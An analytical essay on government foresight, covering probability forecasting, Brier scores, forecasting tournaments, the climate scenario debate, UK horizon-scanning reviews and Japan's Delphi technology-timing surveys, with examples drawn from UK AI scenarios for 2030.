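Suppose an employment ministry could spend £10 million now to prevent a loss of £200 million if AI progress is fast. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of fast progress is above 5%, because 5% of £200 million is £10 million. A ministry that accepts these figures and decides not to spend the money is acting as if the chance were below 5%. If the energy ministry meanwhile spends £60 million on grid connections that will be worth £200 million under fast progress and nothing otherwise, it is acting as if the chance were above 30%.

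If both ministries care only about the average result, they can't both be right, but nobody is likely to notice because neither wrote down a number. If they had, the Treasury could have asked them to explain the difference and, in 2030, started to check whose estimates were better. The forecasters' best argument is probably that a ministry that declines to state a probability still relies on one when it sets its budget, and that an unstated probability is harder to correct.

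Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a more general version in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a person's probability for an event as the price she would pay for a bet on it. If an official pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if AI outperforms experts by 2030, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, she has spent £1.20 and will get £1 back whatever happens. To avoid sure losses like this, she has to set prices that follow the rules of probability.

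That argument requires only consistency, which is much less demanding than accuracy, and it doesn't require a single number. She could buy the first ticket only below 20p and sell it only above 50p, and nobody could exploit her. A range of 20% to 50% would still settle the employment ministry's decision, since all of it is above 5%, but it wouldn't settle the energy ministry's.

### Not knowing the year

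Officials may know something about when a technology will arrive even if they are right, as they often are, that nobody can name the year.

If a technology that hasn't yet arrived has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within twenty years it is about 64%. The most likely year is the first, at 5%, and the chance that it arrives in exactly the tenth year is about 3%. An official who names a single year will therefore almost certainly be wrong. An estimate of 40% within ten years is enough for a ministry to decide whether to start a ten-year programme.

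Nobody would know that the annual chance was exactly 5%. At 2% a year, the chance of the technology arriving within ten years is 18%, and at 10% a year it is 65%. If an official thought these two rates equally likely and ten years passed without the technology, she should lower her confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 30%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking the calibration of probability forecasts takes many forecasts, because no single outcome can prove a 40% forecast right or wrong. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

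Tetlock's first large study followed almost 300 experts who made over 28,000 predictions, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Most did only slightly better than chance. Scoblic and Tetlock report that when the experts were completely certain something would happen, it happened 80% of the time. A minister whom these experts told that an event was certain should have planned for a one in five chance that it would not happen.

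Forecasters need to be calibrated, but they also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three out of ten possible events take place. An official who gave each of the ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped pick out the three. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both qualities, and a lower score is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

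The official who always said 30% scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the three events that happened and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21. A colleague who gave 80% to each of the three and 10% to each of the rest scores 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, for an average of 0.019. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these figures.

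The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, 0.25 if she reports 50% to look cautious, and 0.30 if she reports 0% to look decisive.

### Tournaments inside governments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments among five university teams. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, collected more than a million forecasts on about 500 events from thousands of volunteers.

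In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) explained that IARPA asked the teams to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. His team beat it by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project selected numerate, open-minded people, trained them to think in probabilities, and put the best of them in teams. These forecasters broke questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened, and revised their estimates frequently.

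Scoblic and Tetlock add that the top performers scored 30% better than career intelligence analysts who could read classified material. Some of that gap may come from the way the forecasts were pooled, because the volunteers' forecasts were combined with a well-tuned method, while the analysts traded on an internal prediction market. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concludes in *Can policymakers trust forecasters* that generalists can outperform experts but that the size of their advantage is unsettled.

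Britain opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Users answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, using only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. In about a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. That is an average of about eight each, so the 200 or so regular users probably made most of them. These figures measure participation, and a minister would also want to know the Brier scores, which measure how accurate the forecasts were.

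A similar American programme began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and was relaunched in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025 RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but the programme has since closed. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, of which 298 were scored. Forecasters wrote reasons for about nine in ten forecasts, so an official could see why the crowd believed something as well as how strongly. The archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, which compares them with one another and doesn't measure the crowd's overall accuracy.

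The closure doesn't show that the forecasts were poor. Agencies have their own reasons to adopt or ignore such a programme, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* points out. It urges American intelligence to resume its work on crowd forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis. Interest has continued with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which tries to fit forecasting to the structured techniques that analysts already use.

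### From a scenario to a set of questions

Nobody can score a forecast as vague as "AI transforms the economy". A forecasting question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. They propose breaking each scenario into a cluster of such questions, with dates close enough to be useful. The answers then indicate which scenario is approaching.

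Their example used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control a disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because growth above 10% was very unlikely to begin with.

One can do the same for the British scenario "Transformation Economy", in which two American companies dominate and half of the displaced workers find no new job. AI is equally capable in "Augmented Growth", but in that scenario unemployment holds steady and allied governments agree on safety standards. To find out which of the two is coming, a department could ask the questions below, all with a deadline at the end of 2027. The probabilities are invented.

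| Question | Chance of "yes" if heading for Transformation Economy | Chance of "yes" if heading for Augmented Growth | "Yes" multiplies the odds by | "No" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the official unemployment rate for summer 2027 at least one point higher than a year earlier? | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |
| Do two companies receive at least 80% of British firms' spending on AI models, in a survey named in advance? | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |
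| Have all five governments in the Five Eyes alliance published a joint safety standard for advanced AI? | 10% | 55% | 0.18 | 2 |
| Does an AI system complete month-long software projects half the time, in a test named in advance? | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |

If the department first thinks the two futures equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. A rise in unemployment moves them to 4 to 1 in favour of "Transformation Economy", or 80%. If two companies also dominate and there is no joint standard, the odds become 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The last question, which may interest the press most, can't distinguish these two scenarios, but it would help to tell either of them from "Slow Burn".

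The 94% is too high. Multiplying the odds assumes that the three answers are independent within each scenario, but a trade dispute with America could influence all of them. The calculation also covers only these two futures, so the department should reserve some probability for others.

A question like this improves on an ordinary signpost because the department doesn't have to wait for the event. If forecasters raise the chance of higher unemployment from 20% to 40% in the spring, the department has some months to prepare. Georgetown's Foretell team tried a similar approach on technology and security. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with scenarios for 2025, breaks them into measurable predictors, and compares the crowd's forecasts with past trends. RAND worked with American officials on broad topics, such as which countries would take the lead in AI research, microelectronics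 and software. Someone must divide such topics into narrower questions before a crowd can forecast them.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about assigning probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any was. The IPCC scenario report described the uncertainty due to factors nobody knew to include as impossible to quantify in principle.

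The panel then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the next century, again without probabilities. The top of its earlier range had been 3.5°C. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in 2001 that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely, according to IPCC (2007). He thought experts should judge how likely each scenario was, because decision-makers would otherwise do it themselves without the techniques that IPCC authors describe for controlling well-known biases.

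Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Grübler and others later explained that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the panel's review.

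Schneider was right that users would assign their own probabilities if the scenario writers didn't. One team produced a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C by treating 35 emissions scenarios as equally likely, which the scenario writers had never claimed. *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a review for the American government, found that many others had inferred probabilities by counting scenarios or by assuming that every value in the range was equally likely. This doesn't prove that an expert panel would have agreed on better numbers.

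Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues made the fullest opposing case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They feared that officials would believe whichever experts gave probabilities that suited their own values, and that researchers would concentrate on the parts of the problem they could measure most precisely. They still wanted probabilities, but only at the end, to compare policies, as in robust decision making.

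The American review took a position between the two. It said the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, such as emissions, and weakest when the scenario is a complicated story. A story has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say which futures its probability covers. But the review also said probabilities become more valuable when many different people use the scenarios and can't question the writers.

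By this standard, the British AI scenarios are a mixed case, because they are complicated stories but every department is supposed to use them. The Government Office for Science could have left the five stories without numbers and given rough probabilities for the three capability trajectories, each of which has a fairly clear definition for 2030. Departments would then at least know whether the experts gave the fast trajectory a 2% or a 30% chance.

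### A worst case that people read as the forecast

The later climate dispute concerned RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), its creators wanted a set of pathways covering 99% of the published scenarios, so one pathway had to be near the top of the range. Many people nonetheless called it "business as usual", which suggests that it was the expected outcome.

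Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome and recommended giving the scenarios probabilities. Mann (2020) objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, and other researchers answered that a single set of best estimates could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the scenarios with simulations from four economic and energy models and suggested that the successor to RCP8.5 was unlikely for the second half of the century.

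Climate modellers use new scenarios every few years (Hausfather, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026). The 2026 set has no pathway as high as the highest in the old set, which the designers now call "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, takes this as an admission that tens of thousands of papers relied on impossible futures. RealClimate replies that the modellers were always going to update the scenarios, and that these were projections, not predictions. President Trump said "good riddance" to the old scenario (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2026).

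"Implausible" is weaker than "impossible", and a scenario can become implausible after people act to avoid it. Pielke doesn't think that cheaper renewables or climate policy made the difference here. If he is right, an honest probability would have warned users from the start. If the designers are right, an early estimate might have been reasonable, but users would have needed to see it fall as solar panels got cheaper. Either way, users would have been better off with a probability and a date on which somebody had to revise it than with the name "business as usual", which implied that the scenario was likely but gave them neither.

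### What scenario planners reply

Scenario planners worry about false precision, because an official who reads "37%" may forget that it began as a guess. Lempert and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for this tendency to treat an abstract number as a fact about the world.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested part of this worry in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournaments and rounded them to match verbal categories like those that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. But most of the questions concerned political events within months. The result is a good reason to prefer "70%" to "likely" for next year's election, but a much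 weaker reason to trust the second digit of a forecast about AI in 2040. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves say that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they look three to five years ahead, though *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that Tetlock's first study had no data that could settle this.

The planners also complain that questions precise enough to forecast are too small to matter. Scoblic and Tetlock concede much of this. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish with China kills at least two Americans by December, but a president wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. Question clusters are meant to connect the two kinds of question. But someone still has to decide whether a one-point rise in unemployment is a sign of "Transformation Economy" or of a banking crisis. Brier scores don't measure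 how good that decision is, so a government could still draw the wrong conclusion from excellent forecasts.

The hardest objection to answer is that a forecasting tournament covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Forecasters can do well on 300 questions and be no help with an event that none of the questions covered. Scanning and scenario writing can supply questions the organisers would have missed, which is one reason Scoblic and Tetlock want to keep both methods.

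Each December, a government could also list the year's most important events and count how many its January forecasting questions had covered. If half were missing year after year, ministers would have good reason to keep more money uncommitted, even if the forecasters' scores on the other half were excellent.

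## The case that foresight exercises change little

Sceptics doubt that anyone in government acts on the work of explorers and forecasters, though both groups expect someone to. Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from British officials.

A minister who may leave the post in two years gets little credit for preventing a problem twenty years away, and the money would have to come from something voters want now. Responsibility for responding is also often unclear. A report on robots that care for old people concerns the health, employment and business departments and the Treasury, so each can wait for the others to act. A busy official given five scenarios can also usually find one in which her existing plan succeeds. Because the planners have declined to say how likely that scenario is, she can prepare for it and ignore the others.

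In *Futures Analysis in the Digital Age*, Gustafson (2022) draws on Erik Dahl's work on why governments fail to act on warnings of attack. Dahl thinks officials act only if they already take the threat seriously and the warning is precise. Scenarios are imprecise on purpose and openly fictional, so Gustafson expects officials to find them easy to dismiss. He considers the reply that scenarios make officials more receptive by getting them used to strange possibilities, but thinks it may be too much to expect officials to move money towards a distant threat that may never arrive.

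### The Day review

In 2012 Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary, asked Jon Day to review how departments used horizon scanning. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and had used scans at the Ministry of Defence. The government declassified his review in January 2013 and accepted all its recommendations, according to Chambers (2013), in *New structure to help plan for long term*.

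Jon Day's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) for the Cabinet Office lists 21 departments, agencies and other bodies that scanned regularly. Day thought their analysts were good, but the analysts often set their own tasks, with little idea of what decision the work might inform. The resulting papers were too general to answer a specific question later. Many were long and badly presented, and few explained what they meant for policy. Senior people struggled to find time for issues that might not matter for fifty years, if ever.

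Day also found that departments paid more attention to scans they had commissioned for their own objectives than to scans that cut across government. This suggests that departments would pay less attention to exercises like the Sigma Scan, which covered all of public policy because no single department would do so.

Day was blunter in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013). He described scanners finishing reports that were then "thrown over the wall" to policy officials, with nobody to follow them up. He said most of the government did not know that the Ministry of Defence published a large study of global trends. He also cited an academic's estimate that the government had tried and failed to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s.

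Day didn't name the academic or list the attempts, so the count is weak evidence. But one recent cycle is easy to confirm. In 2010 officials disbanded a network of futures analysts that they considered unwieldy. Ross (2013) notes in *Civil servants have built a telescope* that the Cabinet Office scrapped its security-oriented scanning team the same year and had rebuilt the capability by 2013.

As a remedy, Day proposed making the Cabinet Secretary formally responsible for the work. The Cabinet Secretary would meet a few permanent secretaries, the top officials of departments, two or three times a year to decide what to do about the findings. A second group, made up of directors, would commission and challenge the work, with three or four staff to support them.

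### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the new arrangements in 2013 and 2014. It first heard from outside practitioners, in November 2013 (*Oral evidence*, 2013). Jessica Bland of Nesta, an innovation charity, had found that heads of horizon scanning were sometimes isolated within their departments. She thought a recent Foresight report on manufacturing had got quite far with scenarios for 2050 but perhaps hadn't faced the big decisions or the opportunity costs of different policies. Fiona Lickorish of Cranfield University said the officials she worked with often changed jobs quickly, so her team had to train their replacements.

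In December an MP asked Day to identify the Horizon Scanning Oversight Group. Day first thought it was the Cabinet Secretary's group, then realised it was his own, which officials had renamed GOSH.

The following month, Heywood told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that some Foresight reports were brilliant but that not all of them had had a huge impact on government thinking (*Oral evidence*, 2014). If the new meetings turned out in a couple of years to be theoretical and to change nothing, he said, "we will quietly pack up and move on". Day had already proposed judging the programme by its effect on policy and strategy.

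The committee reported in May 2014. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). He objected that the new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. The government had accepted all of Day's recommendations, including that the Cabinet Secretary appoint an outsider to the top group, but a year later it still hadn't made the appointment.

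The MPs thought the Foresight team's work was outstanding. They blamed its limited influence on its location in the business department and wanted the Government Office for Science moved to the Cabinet Office. Moving it might have helped, but the scanning team that the government closed in 2010 had already been in the Cabinet Office.

In its July reply, printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), the government pointed to the outside experts it had consulted and said it had merged its two central scanning teams. It promised a web presence but declined to move the Office, publish minutes, rename the programme or regularly review scanning in each department. The refusal to hold regular reviews probably matters most for the dispute with the sceptics, because they could have recorded which scans anyone had used.

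In the programme's first year, according to the reply, officials had commissioned more work on big data and started to agree on common assumptions about population. A scan of countries' attempts to control their natural resources had also led to a new group of directors, which would pursue some recommendations. All three achievements were further analysis or meetings, though the directors may have gone on to change a policy.

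The Government Office for Science published several of the first-year papers in December 2014, and the programme was still running in January 2016. Heywood had therefore not ended it, but that doesn't show that it had passed his test. By then the Government Office for Science was telling civil servants that people at the centre could be confident of having a view of the issues across Whitehall, which is a weaker claim than saying that the programme changed what departments do.

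Foresight practitioners had doubts too. *Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, from the School of International Futures (SOIF), predicts that without a formal mechanism, foresight will influence only the "poorly defended margins" of policy. It concedes that any such mechanism would challenge the authority of senior officials. SOIF's *Long-term strategic planning in government* identifies low demand as the main problem, which better reports alone won't solve.

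### The paper on financial fragility

On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, the Queen asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held two forums on her question. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy reported on the second in a letter to her, *Financial and Economic Horizon-Scanning*, dated February 2010.

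Some officials had noticed part of the problem. The Horizon Scanning Centre had written a paper about it in 2006, with the title "Financial Fragility Exposed by a Sudden Interest Rate Shock". In it, the Centre described the rapid growth of global capital markets through derivatives and securitisation (turning loans into investments that banks can sell) and warned that regulators were struggling to keep up with the new products and their risks. Three years earlier, analysts at the Ministry of Defence had warned that economic shocks would spread further as countries became more closely connected.

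Besley and Hennessy mention no response to the Centre's paper. A standing committee of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks, was responsible for acting on such risks. Participants in the forum said that the Authority had spent much of the decade on how firms treated their customers, and that the Bank had cut back its work on financial stability. The committee had rehearsed a bank failure in 2005, too early for the paper to have prompted it.

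The paper's importance is easy to exaggerate. The Centre and its contractors wrote about hundreds of issues, and people remember this one because the crisis happened. The title is also not quite accurate. Rising American interest rates contributed to the crisis, but it spread through mortgage losses and the collapse of lending between banks. Besley and Hennessy also argued that seeing the problem wasn't enough, because officials had to understand the timing and size of the consequences and have a response ready.

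The last of these didn't depend on knowing the date. Britain needed better legislation for dealing with a failing bank, and the government hadn't treated it as a priority after the 2005 rehearsal. When Northern Rock ran out of money in September 2007, ministers had to improvise, and Parliament passed an emergency law the following February. Passing a law in advance would have had little downside if no bank had failed. Foresight is supposed to encourage such precautions, so the episode supports the sceptics even if the paper was vague about everything else.

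Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that her ministers were part of the difficulty, because some found horizon scanning too gloomy and others thought the events it covered were too remote. The forum's participants included the Treasury's top official, the then chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and a former Cabinet Secretary, but nobody volunteered to lead work on a regular summary of financial risks. Besley and Hennessy end the letter by suggesting that the Queen ask for a monthly summary herself, since officials would find it hard to refuse her.

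### Claims of use

Supporters can point to several cases in which officials used foresight. The Register reported in December 2006 that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, had used the new scans to support its bid for money in the 2007 spending review. But an agency that bids for money usually knows what it wants and looks for reasons to ask for it. With 246 papers to choose from, it would probably find some, which is close to the sceptics' point about breadth.

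HSE also produced its own scenarios for 2017, separately from the national scans. According to HSE, workshop participants used them to consider how specific policies would fare if circumstances changed. This is closer to how planners intend scenarios to be used, though HSE's purpose was to test whether scenarios generated discussion and ideas.

The government made a larger claim in its reply to an earlier inquiry, published in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *First Special Report*. It said the Horizon Scanning Centre had made "an important contribution" to a Treasury paper of November 2006 on long-term challenges, which prepared for the same spending review. It didn't say what would have been different without the Centre. If the claim is right, the Centre had access to the Treasury in the year it wrote about financial fragility, so distance from power can't fully explain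 why the warning had so little effect.

RAND Europe updated a quarter of the Sigma papers in 2011, which shows that somebody thought the collection worth maintaining after five years, but not that it influenced anyone's decision. Training figures have the same weakness. Sir Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told MPs in 2013 that the Centre had recently trained more than 100 officials and that over 530 people had accessed its toolkit. He added that he wasn't sure this was a useful metric.

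Lickorish gave the most specific examples. Her team had run a workshop that the environment department used to plan its spending on evidence. It had also written scenarios that fed into guidance for marine planning in English waters by the Marine Management Organisation. She was describing her own clients, and she didn't tell the committee which parts of the guidance the scenarios had altered. Still, both cases fit Day's finding that scanning works better when a particular customer wants it for a particular purpose.

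Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for the national Foresight programme in 2014, gave the Thames barrier as a bigger example. He understood that Britain had it because someone had foreseen rising seas. But the barrier was already working in 1982, twelve years before the programme began, so the programme wasn't responsible for it. The barrier's planners also didn't rely on foresight alone, because a flood in 1953 had killed more than 300 people in England.

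Letwin did give a good reason why outsiders might see too little of the evidence. He wanted to publish the scenarios but wouldn't promise to reveal how departments responded, since foreign governments or companies might exploit the information. Outsiders may also miss work that isn't labelled as horizon scanning. The government's 2014 reply counted its antibiotic resistance strategy, which includes a twenty-year scenario analysis, as horizon scanning in all but name. Sceptics therefore can't assume that foresight had no effect because none has been published, though ministers who keep results private can't expect others to accept them as proof.

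Officials say the AI scenarios for 2030 are widely used, a claim that needs the same caution. The Government Office for Science made the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, when about a fifth of the period it covered had passed. Officials could use the scenarios in the meantime, but companies, councils and universities had little chance to challenge them while AI was advancing very fast.

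A department could test fairly cheaply whether foresight exercises change little. Before a scenario workshop, it would write down its plan, its budget and what would make it change course. Six months later it would record what had changed and why. Some changes would have happened anyway, so a department with several similar programmes could put half of them through the workshop first and compare the two groups. Most departments would find this tedious, but counting workshops and downloads doesn't show whether an exercise changed anything.

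### Three scenarios for the health department

The health department adapted the 2026 AI scenarios to its own work. It kept three of the five and assumed that AI would be highly capable, which suggests that it dropped "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the two in which progress slows.

A health department that wants to know whether hospitals could cope with AI that does much of a doctor's work can reasonably start by assuming that such AI exists, just as a hospital can hold a fire drill without predicting a fire. Officials have limited time, and very capable AI would probably strain a health service more than slow progress would.

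The assumption becomes a forecast when the department uses the three scenarios to make a decision that would go wrong in the other two. Suppose that training fewer radiologists would save £300 million if AI can read most medical images unaided, but would cost £900 million in delays and temporary staff if it can't. The plan would break even on average if there were a 25% chance that AI falls short. Officials who test the plan only in futures where AI succeeds will approve it, and so act as if that chance were below 25%. They may be right, given how quickly AI has improved, but they will not have discussed that estimate or had to defend it.

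The department's choice of futures fits existing government policy. In its ten-year health plan of 2025, the government already aimed to make the National Health Service the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and rapid progress in AI suits that aim better than slow progress. The choice therefore does not clearly contradict the sceptics, even though the department seems to have dropped the futures that would disturb hospitals least.

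If those were the three scenarios the department kept, they also all assume high adoption. This seems optimistic, given that the health secretary had to ban the health service from buying fax machines in 2018. The department could add a fourth scenario, in which AI is very capable but hospitals are slow to use it. For any decision that is hard to reverse, it should also bring back one of the slow futures or say how unlikely it thinks they are.

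### Giving foresight an owner

Other governments have tried to secure attention by giving foresight a permanent place. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The government must send parliament a report on the future once a term, and the committee drafts the reply. The report therefore has a deadline and readers from several parties who stay when a minister resigns. But the committee has little direct say over laws or budgets, so a ministry can take part in the discussion without changing its plans.

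Singapore began its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after the SARS epidemic. It placed the programme close to the prime minister, in the office that coordinates national security. Gustafson calls the country a world leader in the field. However, the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its ministers can expect to be in power when a long-term investment produces results. A country whose government changes every few years could copy the programme and benefit much less.

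Working close to senior officials can also put a foresight office at risk. From 1997 the National Intelligence Council, which serves the US director of national intelligence, published *Global Trends* about every four years, usually around the start of a presidential term. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which prepared the report. Her office said that the group had pursued a political agenda and that the draft of the next report violated professional standards.

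The closure can be evidence either for or against the report's influence. It was easy to carry out, perhaps because no agency needed the report for its daily work. But officials rarely bother to attack a document they expect everyone to ignore, which suggests they thought this one might have some effect.

The British armed forces have found a stronger protection in tying funding to foresight. According to Gustafson, analysts at the Ministry of Defence write a broad study of global trends about thirty years ahead, then a narrower one on how wars may be fought in twenty years. The army, navy and air force must each convince a joint command that their plans fit the agreed picture before they receive funds. For the army, the process led to a design for a 2035 force with some units up to a third smaller, and in February 2018 the design won support for further experiments.

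The design would change the army only if its generals agreed and someone funded it. The trends study is only informally linked to the national security strategy, and Gustafson reports that it hasn't always had the expected influence. The services may also learn to describe what they already wanted in the study's language, as organisations do when funding depends on the wording.

Gustafson also worries that a force built on horizon scanning will reflect the scanners' mistakes. An aircraft carrier may serve for 35 years or more, so a mistake that influences what gets built could do much more harm than a report that is ignored. He would rather use foresight to argue for equipment and organisations that can adapt quickly. One British officer told him that the army spends too long deciding whether to paint its vehicles tan for deserts or green for forests, and that it matters more how fast soldiers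 could paint them red if they were sent to Mars.

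## How well the timing of technological change has been forecast

British officials avoid giving dates for new technologies, but the Japanese government has asked experts for them about every five years since 1971. It uses a Delphi survey, which the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs. The twelfth survey covers about 836 topics up to 2055. NISTEP's invitation to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), asks experts how important each topic is and when it will be realised.

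A survey topic usually specifies a stage, which may be scientific understanding, development, practical use or widespread use. NISTEP takes the median answer as the forecast. Some of these forecasts are now more than fifty years old, and no other country has repeated such a survey for so long without a break. Japan therefore probably has the best data for testing whether anyone can predict when technological change will happen.

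### What arrived in Japan

In 2009, panels of experts reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research foundation, compared the surveys at roughly twenty years after each one. The percentages below come from its *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011).

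| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes are partial, and the reviewers used that category generously. In 1992, experts expected that by 2016 people would help to balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy and producing less waste heat. The 2009 panel recorded this as partly realised, more than five years early. The fall in full successes doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse, because the later surveys had more questions about scientific understanding and widespread use. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering, and judges often rate such forecasts as partly realised.

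We can also learn almost nothing about timing from the 70% figure. NISTEP did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because reviewers often can't tell what year something like widespread use began. If experts expected a technology in 1985 and it arrived in 2008, NISTEP counted the forecast as a success.

A later review, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001. The reviewers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the unclear cases. They too found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part.

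Experts in 1971 expected a worldwide network for booking hotels and transport by 1980, which the internet later made possible. Experts in 1992 expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, in almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Reviewers attributed about 30% of the failed topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to another technology taking over. A ministry would have got a more useful answer by asking when people would exchange data across borders than by asking about ISDN.

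### Dates that keep moving

NISTEP repeats some topics from one survey to the next, which shows how the forecast dates change. The table below gives the dates forecast for a treatment to stop cancers from spreading. Some surveys up to 1992 have two dates because separate panels on medicine and life science answered the same question.

| Survey | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
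| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 1997 | 2013 | 16 |
| 2010 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general use | 13 or 22 |

For 33 years, experts kept predicting that the treatment was about the same number of years away. Yokoo notes that predicted dates in these surveys normally fall 15 to 20 years after the survey. Experts may choose that range when they think something is possible but can't see how anyone will do it.

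In its 1997 survey, NISTEP repeated 380 topics unchanged from 1992 and compared the dates experts gave for them. The average expected date had moved 6.3 years later in five years, so experts expected a longer wait than in 1992. That figure probably exaggerates the usual delay, since NISTEP had less reason to repeat questions about technologies that had already arrived.

In the same survey, experts forecast dates for care robots, which a health ministry might want to know about. Experts on information technology expected robots to be in practical use in medical care support by 2010. Health experts expected robots caring for severely disabled people to be widespread by 2012, and experts on cities gave 2014 for homes with robots that help people eat and bathe. The feeding robot that won Japan's prize in 2006 came before all three dates, but homes with robots that help with both eating and bathing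 are still rare. An official could call these forecasts early or late, depending on whether she cared about a working product or widespread use.

Some technologies arrived much sooner than expected. In 1997 the experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. They answered just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep, who had been born the previous July, so the event they placed 18 years away had probably already happened. Yokoo blames the use of the median answer, which hides the forecasts of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

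Other developments besides Dolly also came sooner than experts expected. Reviewers checked each survey after twenty years and found that 20–30% of the topics expected to come true after the date of the check had already done so, at least in part. In life science, 29 of the 46 topics that experts in the 1992 survey had put after 2010 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two had.

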